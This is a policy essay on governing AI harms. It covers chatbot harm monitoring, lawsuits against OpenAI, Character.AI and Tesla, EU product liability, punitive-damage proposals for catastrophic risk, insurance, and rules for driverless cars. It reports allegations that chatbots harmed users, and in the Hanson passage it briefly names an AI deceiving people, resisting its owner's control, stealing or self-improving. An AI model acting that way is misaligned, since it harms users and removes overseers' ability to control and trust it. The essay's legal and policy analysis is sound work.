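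Companies would first have to measure the same things. OpenAI counts signs of mental illness and emotional reliance, while Anthropic looks for conversations that could distort a user's judgement, so their figures can't be compared directly. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) point out in *Brainrot* that toxicity is visible in a single message, whereas dependence on a chatbot may become apparent only over a whole conversation or several. Their keyword search found only 10 papers on harms to thinking and mental health among about 18,000 published at leading AI conferences in 2025.

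### Who holds the data

AI developers have most of the early evidence but often can't see what happens to their users. A developer can read a conversation about suicide without knowing whether the person later went to hospital, and the hospital may not know about the conversation. Gomez and colleagues call a similar split "detection asymmetry" and give it as a reason for mandatory reporting.

Companies have little reason to volunteer the information. A report may lead to an investigation or a lawsuit, and a company that searches carefully for harm will look worse than a competitor that doesn't search. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some figures anyway, but only in one-off studies. Regular monitoring would require them to keep publishing even when the figures are embarrassing.

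No single company can see every pattern, because people with the same problem may use different chatbots. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a regulator or an independent body could combine the companies' figures. In the meantime, developers could share totals and trends through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, without revealing individual conversations or trade secrets.

Even complete access to the developers' data would leave gaps. The Russian influence campaign left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence work, journalism and outside audits uncovered it. In the Moltbook case, the relevant data belonged to the platform, not the maker of the AI model. A reporting system would need information from hospitals, intelligence agencies and the companies that build products on other firms' models.

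### Privacy and cost

Mandatory monitoring would require companies to search private conversations for signs of mental illness. A list of users who had discussed suicide could seriously harm the people on it if hackers stole it or an employer obtained it. Some users might stop confiding in a chatbot that would have directed them to help. Detected cases would then fall, and the product would appear safer than it was.

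A regulator could reduce the danger by collecting weekly totals instead of conversations or names, and by withholding figures for groups so small that a reader could identify someone. Companies could delete the individual labels after counting them, although they would have to keep some evidence for auditors. These safeguards don't answer the objection that the software shouldn't be analysing such conversations at all. That objection is weaker against a company that already analyses them for its own purposes than against a law that forces every company to start.

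Gomez and colleagues also want companies to treat an incident as more severe if it affects a child or someone with signs of mental illness. This makes sense because the same reply can do far more harm to a vulnerable person. But companies would have to attach sensitive labels to individual accounts, which is more intrusive than counting cases in a random sample.

Checking the sample would be a modest cost for a large company. If trained reviewers spent ten minutes on each of the 700 flagged users, the work would take about 117 hours a week, or roughly three full-time jobs. Building reliable detection software and testing it in many languages would probably cost much more.

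Small companies would learn less from weekly monitoring. At the same rate, a chatbot with 100,000 users would have about 70 cases a week, with a standard deviation of about 8. A 10% rise would add seven cases, which the company couldn't distinguish from chance in any one week. This is a good reason to limit weekly monitoring to products with many users and to rely on complaints and reports of individual cases for the rest.

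### Has any regulator adopted it?

Gomez and colleagues found that no AI framework used tolerance-based monitoring as of April 2026. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks companies to monitor their models after release, which could reveal patterns, but sets no level at which a pattern becomes reportable. Illinois's law of July 2026 kept California's single-incident condition. It is less clear whether any regulator outside the United States and the EU has since begun tolerance-based monitoring.

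Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a warning system modelled on banking rules and suggests that two American federal agencies run it: the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. Neither can force companies to report AI incidents without new powers, so Mehta suggests starting with a voluntary pilot. Some of its safeguards would tighten when AI capabilities advance unusually fast. But the system covers models that companies use internally, so it would not detect a rise in distress among the public.

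California's law on companion chatbots comes closer because it requires a yearly count of crisis referrals from July 2027. The count covers referral notices, so one user may appear in it several times. The law sets no baseline and specifies no response if the number rises. A yearly figure would also reveal a sudden increase months too late. To turn the counts into a warning system, California would have to ask for them more often, along with the number of users.

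## Can courts make developers pay for the harm?

Courts have begun to make developers pay, but slowly and in few cases. In August 2025 a federal jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, and the company was still appealing in November 2026. Character.AI and Google settled with families who blamed chatbots for their children's suicides, so no jury heard those cases. None of the other suits over chatbot deaths appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026. Liability works best when a product seriously injures an identifiable person and its maker has the money to pay.

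### What a claimant must prove

Most people who sue over an injury allege negligence. They must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person or company would have, and caused their injury as a result. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

B < P × L

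where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the loss it would prevent, and L is the size of that loss. If an age check would cost $2 million a year and prevent a 10% yearly chance of a $50 million loss, the expected loss is $5 million, so a company that leaves it out is careless.

Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, where a builder who damages a neighbour's house must pay even after taking every precaution. Courts have traditionally kept this category small, and it has not included software.

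Product liability makes companies pay for injuries from defective products. The defect can be a mistake in manufacturing, a dangerous design or a missing warning. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which supports Tesla, describes the two tests Florida courts use for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unsafe. For a chatbot, the alternative might be a version that stops role-playing when a user mentions suicide.

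### Why causation is the hardest step

A claimant must also show that the injury would probably not have happened without the defendant's conduct. "Probably" means a chance above 50%. If researchers know only that a product raises the rate of some harm by a proportion x, the chance that it caused any one case is

x / (1 + x)

The probability that a product caused a particular user's harm exceeds 50% only when the product more than doubles the rate of that harm. American courts have used this reasoning in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals. A chatbot that raised its users' suicide rate by 80% would cause 44% of their suicides, but no family could win on the statistics alone.

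In the earlier illustration, a chatbot added 1,080 suicides to 108,000 that would have happened anyway. The chance that the chatbot caused any given death would be about 1%, so every family could lose in court and the company would pay nothing. A court could instead make the company pay every family 1% of its loss. At $10 million per death, each family would get about $99,000, and the company would pay $10.8 billion in total, which is the full cost of the deaths it caused. Courts have rarely gone that far. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women whose mothers had taken the drug DES seek damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. But those women blamed a particular drug for their injuries, and the only thing they couldn't identify was the company that had made their mothers' pills.

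Real claimants have more than statistics, because chat logs record what a chatbot told a particular person. The case of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy who died, shows what such logs can and can't prove. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They allege that ChatGPT first recommended medical supervision, then drew up a plan for her to stop her anti-seizure medicine without a doctor's approval, and later dismissed her worsening symptoms. According to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*, the complaint says the medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy and found a low level of the medicine in her body.

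That finding supports the family's account because it fits a patient who had stopped taking her medicine. But people with epilepsy sometimes die this way while taking their medicine, and OpenAI could argue that she had already decided to stop. The family therefore has to prove both that the advice led her to stop and that stopping caused her death.

Suicide cases are usually harder to win. Courts traditionally treated suicide as the act of the person who died, so the defendant had not legally caused the death. They made exceptions for defendants, such as hospitals, that had a duty to prevent suicide. Families suing a chatbot company must persuade a court that the company had a similar duty, or that its product drove the person to suicide.

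### The chatbot cases

Megan Garcia of Florida brought the best-known early case in 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had been talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users create characters and talk to them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), the suit alleged that he felt he had fallen in love with one of the chatbots, and that the company neither told his mother nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Garcia also sued Google, which had a licensing deal with Character.AI.

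In May 2025 the federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas in its conversations. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. At this point in a lawsuit a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Conway therefore made no finding about why Sewell died.

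In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and others brought by families in Colorado, Texas and New York. The companies did not publish the terms.

Adam Raine's parents have sued OpenAI. In a statement quoted by Hindustan Times, the company blames Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It also says he tried to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Under California law, misuse defeats a product claim completely only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Otherwise a jury can reduce the damages to reflect the user's share of the fault.

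OpenAI's own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning makes it hard to call a teenager's confiding in a chatbot extraordinary. But the company published that estimate in October 2025, six months after Adam died, so the family's lawyers will need internal records to show what it knew before his death.

More suits followed in 2026. The table lists what the claimants allege, and no court has found any of it to be true.

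| Date | Claimant | Allegation against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | State of Florida | ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide |
| 14 October | eight state attorneys general, each in their own state's court | the company marketed ChatGPT as safe but designed it in ways that exposed children to serious risks |
| 16 October | family of Mathias Habib, aged 15 | ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom |
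| 16 October | Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, in separate suits | months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis |
| 27 October | parents of Bowen Wan | ChatGPT coached her to stop her epilepsy medicine |
| November | James Gates | ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him |

*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. It also reports that courts have rejected chatbot makers' attempts to use Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from suits over what their users post. The defence fits chatbots poorly because the company's own system writes the replies.

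The eight states rely on consumer protection law, as Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) explain in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*. A state can generally win such a case by showing that a company misled the public, without proving that a chatbot caused any particular death. This avoids the hardest part of the families' cases, but the penalties usually go to the state rather than to the families.

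Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group representing the families, expects the three suits it announced on 16 October to join *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. One judge can then handle shared questions about the design of GPT-4o, the model at issue, but each family still has to prove its own injury.

### The verdict against Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible, and in February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

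Compensatory damages make up for the loss, while punitive damages punish the defendant and deter others. The jury put the total loss at about $129 million and Tesla's share at $42.6 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled with the victims.

Tesla told the appeals court that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' lawyers had argued that the car should have refused to run Autopilot on that kind of road, monitored the driver with a camera and braked for hazards outside its lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replies that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It adds that automatic braking for objects outside the lane could make a car stop unnecessarily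 and be hit from behind.

The Chamber is right that Florida law judges a product by what was technically possible when the company made it. But that helps Tesla less on two of the three features, because General Motors had offered both a driver-facing camera and a limit to mapped highways in its Super Cruise system since 2017, though on only one Cadillac model. Tesla has a better argument about the accelerator, because a driver who overrides the system might have crashed without it. The victims answer that Tesla had misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was (Curley 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*), which would mean he took his eyes off the road because he trusted the car.

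Uthmeier, the attorney general who had sued OpenAI less than six weeks earlier, took Tesla's side in the appeal. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that he wants the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The limit would cut the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

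Electrek also reports that the trial judge penalised Tesla for wilful violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the victims did not exist. Without that data, the jury would have known much less about the last seconds before the crash. Chatbot cases depend at least as heavily on company records.

### Europe's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives claimants more help with evidence. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Claimants can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not for discrimination or purely financial loss, so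 claims over a biased loan program would fall outside it.

A claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, but must prove a defect, damage and a causal link. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can then try to prove the opposite.

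In Wan's case, rules like these would probably help her parents obtain records of how OpenAI tested the model's medical advice. They would help less in showing whether she would have stopped her medicine anyway, which depends on her state of mind rather than the complexity of the software.

The directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, so it gives companies a reason to avoid ordinary injuries but no extra reason to prevent wider dangers. It also has to be put into national law. In a country that missed the December deadline, a claimant generally couldn't invoke the directive itself against a private company, although judges would have to interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they could. Products already on the market stay under the old rules unless their makers substantially modify them, which could lead to disputes over whether chatbots updated every few weeks have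 been substantially modified.

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, but the EU never adopted it. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, reads both texts as recognizing that the opacity of AI systems puts injured people at a disadvantage.

### Charging in advance for a catastrophe

Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but only up to the amount it could pay. A company that caused a $10 trillion loss would go bankrupt after paying a small part of it, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

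The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes an accident small enough for a court to compensate, but the same conduct could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, but Weil would drop that condition. He would also apply strict liability to the training and deployment of advanced AI, and require developers to carry insurance.

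For the charge to match the risk, the punitive damages in each accident must equal

p × L / q

where p is the chance of catastrophe from one deployment, L is the loss it would cause, and q is the chance that the deployment leads to a compensable accident. Suppose p is one in 100,000 and L is $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 million. If one deployment in ten leads to an accident, each accident must carry $1 billion in punitive damages. For a $10 million injury, that is 100 times the compensation.

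The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages would be constitutional. At a ratio of 9 to 1, a court could add $90 million in punitive damages per accident. The developer would pay this in only one deployment in ten, so the expected punitive damages are $9 million per deployment, or 9% of the expected loss. Under Florida's usual limit of 3 to 1, they are 3% of the expected loss.

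The Court has allowed higher ratios when a defendant's conduct could have done much more harm than it did. In 1993 it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly for that reason. But in 2007 it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. Almost everyone a catastrophe would hurt is outside the lawsuit, so this ruling may be a more serious obstacle for Weil than the ratio. A legislature can raise a state's own limit on punitive damages but can't change the limits set by the Constitution.

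The size of the award also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. The other numbers in this table are the same as before.

| Chance of catastrophe per deployment | Expected loss | Punitive damages per accident | Ratio to a $10 million injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in 10,000 | $1 billion | $10 billion | 1,000 to 1 |
| one in 100,000 | $100 million | $1 billion | 100 to 1 |
| one in a million | $10 million | $100 million | 10 to 1 |
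| one in 10 million | $1 million | $10 million | 1 to 1 |

Each side could hire a respectable expert, and the two estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred. A jury would then choose between an award that any large company could pay and one that would ruin most of them.

A developer could also reduce what it pays without making a catastrophe less likely. If better customer support cut the chance of a compensable accident from 10% to 1%, the expected charge would fall from $100 million to $10 million while the risk of catastrophe stayed the same. A court could respond by raising the damages to $10 billion per accident, but it would have to know that the chance of an accident had fallen. The method works well only when the precautions that prevent small accidents also prevent large ones.

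The economist Robin Hanson suggested a simpler scheme in 2023, which he called "foom liability" after a slang term for an AI system that improves itself explosively fast. He would charge damages of

(M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm and lawmakers choose the values of M and F. N is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. They include an AI system that improves itself, deceives people on purpose, resists its owner's control or steals, as well as an owner who fails to monitor it. If M is zero and F is 2, a $10 million injury costs the company $80 million when three signs contributed and $2.56 billion when all eight did.

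Under Hanson's formula, a jury doesn't have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, although lawmakers have to make much the same guess when they choose F. The extra payment also depends on features that plausibly make an AI system dangerous. The Tesla crash would bring little or no extra charge, while an intrusion by an AI agent that had deceived its operators could bring a large one. If courts treated the extra payment as punitive damages, the same constitutional limits would apply to it.

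Neither proposal covers near misses, because without an injury there is nothing to sue over. If the most dangerous systems caused no smaller accidents before a catastrophe, developers would expect to pay almost nothing for the risk.

### When the defendant can't pay

The money to pay for harm can disappear quickly. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, and it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that lists high costs as the first reason, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*, so lawsuits were probably not the main cause of the bankruptcy.

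*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a new firm, Smirks and Pangs, as the buyer of the company's app and Disney as the buyer of a technology licence and some other assets. The two deals would bring in about $45 million in cash if the court approves them, which is roughly what the jury made Tesla pay in compensation for one death and one injury. The costs of the bankruptcy come out of the sale proceeds first, and the company lists more than 200 creditors.

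Character.AI asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A sale on these terms normally lets the buyer run the platform without taking on old injury claims. People who still have claims must seek a share of the sale money, an insurance payment or another defendant. This is a good reason for families to also sue a start-up's wealthy partners, such as Google, which was a defendant in the earlier settlements. Several states have also sued Character.AI, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

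The chance of bankruptcy also weakens a company's incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose a company worth $50 million runs a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected loss is $10 million, but the company can lose no more than $50 million, so its own expected loss is $500,000. It has no financial reason to spend $1 million on a safeguard that would remove the danger.

### Insurance

Compulsory insurance could fix part of that problem, because the insurer would pay victims up to the policy limit and charge careless companies more. Tran observes that private insurers do best where victims are easy to identify and losses are easy to measure. Some insurers have begun testing policies that cover losses from chatbot errors. For very large accidents, such as those at nuclear plants, governments often have to cover what private insurers won't.

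Other insurers are withdrawing cover for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. A business whose general policy includes such an exclusion may have no cover for a chatbot's bad advice, which could leave a victim with nobody able to pay.

Weil's proposal is also hard to combine with insurance. California does not let companies insure against punitive damages, on the view that a wrongdoer should feel the punishment. Lawmakers who wanted insurers to price the risk of catastrophe would have to change that rule. Insurers would also have to price an event that has never happened, and a policy with a $1 billion limit would cover one ten-thousandth of a $10 trillion loss.

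### Scattered victims, secret settlements and delay

If a chatbot costs ten million people $50 each, the total is $500 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $50. A class action lets one group of claimants sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. In October 2026, a federal appeals court overturned a ruling that let thousands of Californians sue as a class. They said Tesla had misled them about its cars' self-driving hardware. According to Báo Gia Lai's *Tòa phúc thẩm Mỹ hủy quyết định cho phép kiện tập thể*, the claimants had not shown that every member of the class saw the company's statements. Chatbot users may find it even harder to sue as a class over what a chatbot told them, because each user had a different conversation.

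Developers are also harder to hold liable when they and the people harmed are in different countries. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American firm's open model. A patient who gets bad advice can probably sue the local company, but the law hasn't settled whether the American firm owes anything. The new EU directive partly addresses this by letting claimants sue an importer or representative in Europe when the manufacturer is elsewhere.

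A secret settlement compensates the family that signs it and spares them a trial. But it leaves the next family without a ruling on causation, and other developers and their insurers can't see how much the developer paid. Tesla resolved many earlier suits over its driving software, or had them dismissed, before trial. Settled cases can still have effects. Character.AI placed new limits on minors while it was under pressure, and the Los Angeles Times credits the high-profile suits with prompting California politicians to pass chatbot laws.

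More than seven years passed between the crash in the Benavides case and Tesla's latest appeal. AI products change much faster. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the San Francisco court will be judging a model that ChatGPT users can no longer choose. The court's rulings could still affect the design of newer models, which may share features that hold a user's attention, but thousands of people could suffer the same harm before the first verdict.

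### When liability deters too much

Business groups say large awards act as a tax on innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that Tesla lost because it had added one safety feature and the jury thought it should have added more, so manufacturers will learn to add none. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability rewards companies for making safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both sides have a financial interest in the answer, and a single verdict under appeal can't show which is right.

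Liability could over-deter a company whose chatbot both harms and helps people. Suppose the chatbot causes 500 suicides a year and prevents 1,500. At $10 million per death, full liability would cost the company $5 billion a year, and it would receive nothing for the lives saved. If the company responded by shutting down all conversations about despair, there would be 1,000 more deaths a year. In practice, the company would probably pay for far fewer than 500 deaths because most families couldn't prove causation, so the real incentive could be too weak or too strong.

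The choice of legal test affects this risk. Under negligence or a test that compares alternative designs, a company can defend a feature by showing that it does more good than harm. Strict liability for every death would not allow that defense, and adding punitive damages would make a useful but risky service more expensive to offer. Courts can reduce the risk by asking whether a specific change, such as handing a suicidal user over to a human, would have saved lives without taking the help away from everyone else.

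## When should rules apply before harm occurs, and which rules fit which harm?

Rules that apply before harm occurs are most useful where the threat of a lawsuit is weak, and most harmful where they hold back a product that would have saved lives. Companion chatbots, medical models, driverless cars and models that criminals use for hacking differ in both respects, so no single rule suits them all.

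### Shavell's four conditions

The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared lawsuits and regulation as ways of reducing accidents. In his analysis, the choice depends on four conditions:

- **Knowledge.** If a company knows more than a regulator about its risks and the cost of precautions, liability lets it act on that knowledge. A regulator would have to guess.
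- **Ability to pay.** A company that couldn't pay for the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it, which favours rules.
- **Chance of a suit.** Rules also do better when victims are unlikely to sue, for instance because they can't trace the harm to anyone.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts spend money only after harm occurs, while inspectors have to check careful and careless companies alike.

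Suppose victims sue in 60% of cases and the company can pay half of what it owes. It then expects to pay 30 cents for each dollar of harm, so it will skip a safeguard that costs 40 cents for every dollar of harm prevented. A regulator could require the safeguard, but a single rule for a whole industry will demand too much of some companies and too little of others. Shavell (1984) therefore concludes in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that combining liability with regulation is generally better than using either alone. The rule sets a minimum for everyone, and the threat of a suit gives the riskiest companies a reason to exceed it.

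| | Who knows more about the risk? | Could the company pay? | Would victims sue? | Which costs less to run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | the company, if it studies its own logs | large companies could, start-ups often couldn't | after a death, but rarely over isolation | rules on a few features that millions use |
| Medical model | the developer at first, a regulator after trials | usually, with insurance | often not, because patients may never learn that software misread a scan | rules, if the software has one defined use |
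| Driverless car | the company, though crashes leave public records | large operators could | usually, because a crash has a time, a place and a known vehicle | courts, for ordinary crashes |
| General-purpose model used for cybercrime | the developer about the model, intelligence agencies about the attackers | not for the largest attacks | rarely, because victims can't tell which model the criminals used | rules on a few developers |

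The case for advance rules is strongest for cybercrime and weakest for driverless cars, even though cars kill far more people. For chatbots, the case is stronger when people are unlikely to sue, as when an app makes a million people slightly lonelier, than when someone dies and the family can sue.

### Design duties and age limits

A design duty requires a company to build a product in a certain way. California, for example, requires companion chatbots to remind children to take breaks. Such a duty fits harm from a product that works as its maker intended, because testing would find no fault. It also suits ongoing harms, because a regulator needs evidence that a feature raises the rate of harm but doesn't have to identify the people it hurt.

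Companies can obey the wording of such a duty and still defeat its purpose. If the law requires a reminder every three hours, a company complies even when a child dismisses each one and keeps chatting. Lawmakers could instead require a result, such as a fall in the share of children who chat past midnight. That rule would be harder to evade, but it would depend on the company measuring the result honestly.

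Age limits depend on software that guesses a user's age or on identity documents. Suppose an app has 10 million users, a million of them under 18, and its software correctly identifies 90% of the children but mistakes 5% of the adults for children. The app would keep out 900,000 children, let 100,000 through and block 450,000 adults until they proved their age. Their documents would then be a target for theft. Some of the excluded children would move to a less careful app, and others would lose a chatbot that had directed them to sources of help. Age limits make most sense for material that is unsuitable for any child, such as sexual role-play. They are less suited to preventing suicide, because adults are also at risk.

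### Approval before sale, and recall

Drug makers must show in trials that a product is safe and effective before selling it. This rule suits a medical AI model with one defined use, because testers can run the model on scans with known diagnoses, and patients can't judge its quality themselves.

Approval suits a general-purpose chatbot poorly because there is no single use to test. Developers also change their models often. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes nearly weekly updates to model weights. If each update needed a six-month trial, a company that ran one trial at a time could release only two updates a year, and safety fixes would be delayed too.

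People can die while a useful program is held back for testing. Suppose a regulator requires a two-year trial of a program that finds tumours. A good program would save 1,000 lives a year, and a bad one would cause 3,000 deaths a year until doctors noticed the problem. If they took two years to notice, immediate release would save 2,000 people if the program were good and kill 6,000 if it were bad. The trial would save lives on average only if the chance of a bad program were above 25%. If good monitoring revealed the problem in six months, a bad program would kill 1,500 people, and that chance would have to be above 57%.

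Monitoring helps only if somebody can then withdraw or repair the product, which is the purpose of a recall. Recalls fit malfunctions in products the maker can trace, such as Tesla's cars with Autopilot. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can restore an earlier version within hours. But if a developer has published a model's weights, the copies people have downloaded will keep working after a recall.

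Recall also requires somebody to notice the fault. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a system for reporting harmful events after release, because even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent all of them. Recall is a poor remedy when people slowly become more dependent on a chatbot, because there may be no identifiable fault to repair.

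### Driverless cars and the cost of waiting

Suppose a driverless system is 10% safer than human drivers and takes over all driving in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year. It would save 4,000 lives a year, but 36,000 people would still die on the roads. Their families could all blame one company's software, while the people it saved would never know it. A regulator who responded only to complaints might therefore ban the system despite the lives it saves.

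The average also doesn't show who gains. Drunk drivers are involved in roughly 30% of American road deaths, so a sober, attentive driver is safer than average. Letting the car drive itself could make that person's own car more dangerous even as other people's cars became safer.

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, modelled the effects of releasing driverless cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers or waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of their short-term scenarios and all of their long-term ones, in many cases more than half a million. The fleets were hypothetical, because no company then had a commercial driverless service to study.

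In the 10% example, waiting five years for a better system would lead to 20,000 more deaths. Early release could still do more harm than good if it provoked a backlash. Suppose a scandal over early crashes delayed a system that was 90% safer than human drivers by one year, while the 10% safer system stayed on the road. That year, 36,000 people would die instead of 4,000, and the 32,000 extra deaths would outnumber the 20,000 lives saved by five years of early use.

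A regulator would also need to know that the system was 10% safer, and deaths are too rare to show this quickly. At roughly the American rate of 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average 2.75 deaths over 220 million miles. A system that was no safer would cover that distance without a death about 6% of the time by luck. Researchers therefore compare injuries and crashes, which are more common.

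Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, drove the 220 million miles without human drivers up to March 2026. Waymo (2026) reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, gives the difference in serious crashes as 45, which implies about 48 for human drivers and three for Waymo. Because three is such a small count, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 99%.

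Other studies also find large reductions, though they measure different things:

| Study | Waymo miles | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, 2025 | 56.7 million | 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections |
| Study of insurance claims, with the reinsurer Swiss Re | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
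| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026 | driverless operation in the same areas and years | 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to police |

The first row comes from Waymo's summary of its paper and the second from *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports the third, which matters most because the researchers who produced it work for an insurer-funded body, not for Waymo. Nobody has shown that the 68% reduction applies to deaths on every road, but if it did, 12,800 people would die each year instead of 40,000.

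Jang's own study is about the kinds of crashes driverless cars have. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit another vehicle about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit it. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. Jang found no sign in the data that sudden braking by the driverless cars caused this pattern.

This evidence has several limits. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, and Waymo's public comparison uses human crash rates for surface streets, which exclude motorways. The operators write the crash reports themselves. About half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved a car with no occupants to injure, which explains about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that hurt someone.

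Nearly all of the record also comes from one company, Waymo, which had 455 of the 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024 under the stricter of Jang's two definitions of driverless operation. Few other operators publish the mileage needed to work out a crash rate. Rough substitutes can mislead, as *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) acknowledges about its own figure of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The incidents include near misses and come from several jurisdictions, while the miles were driven only in California.

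In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. A regulator could use these results to keep the system off public roads without waiting for a death.

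A sensible rule would require each self-driving system to pass an outside test, start in a limited area and expand as its crash record improved. It would not require near-perfection, because human drivers would keep killing people while regulators waited for it. Operators would have to publish their mileage as a condition of their permits.

### Licences for users and outside audits

A licence restricts who may use a dangerous product, as with explosives. A developer could check a customer's identity and employer before switching on a model's advanced hacking functions. Licensing fits misuse, particularly where honest users need the same ability as criminals. Security teams, for example, look for flaws in software to repair them.

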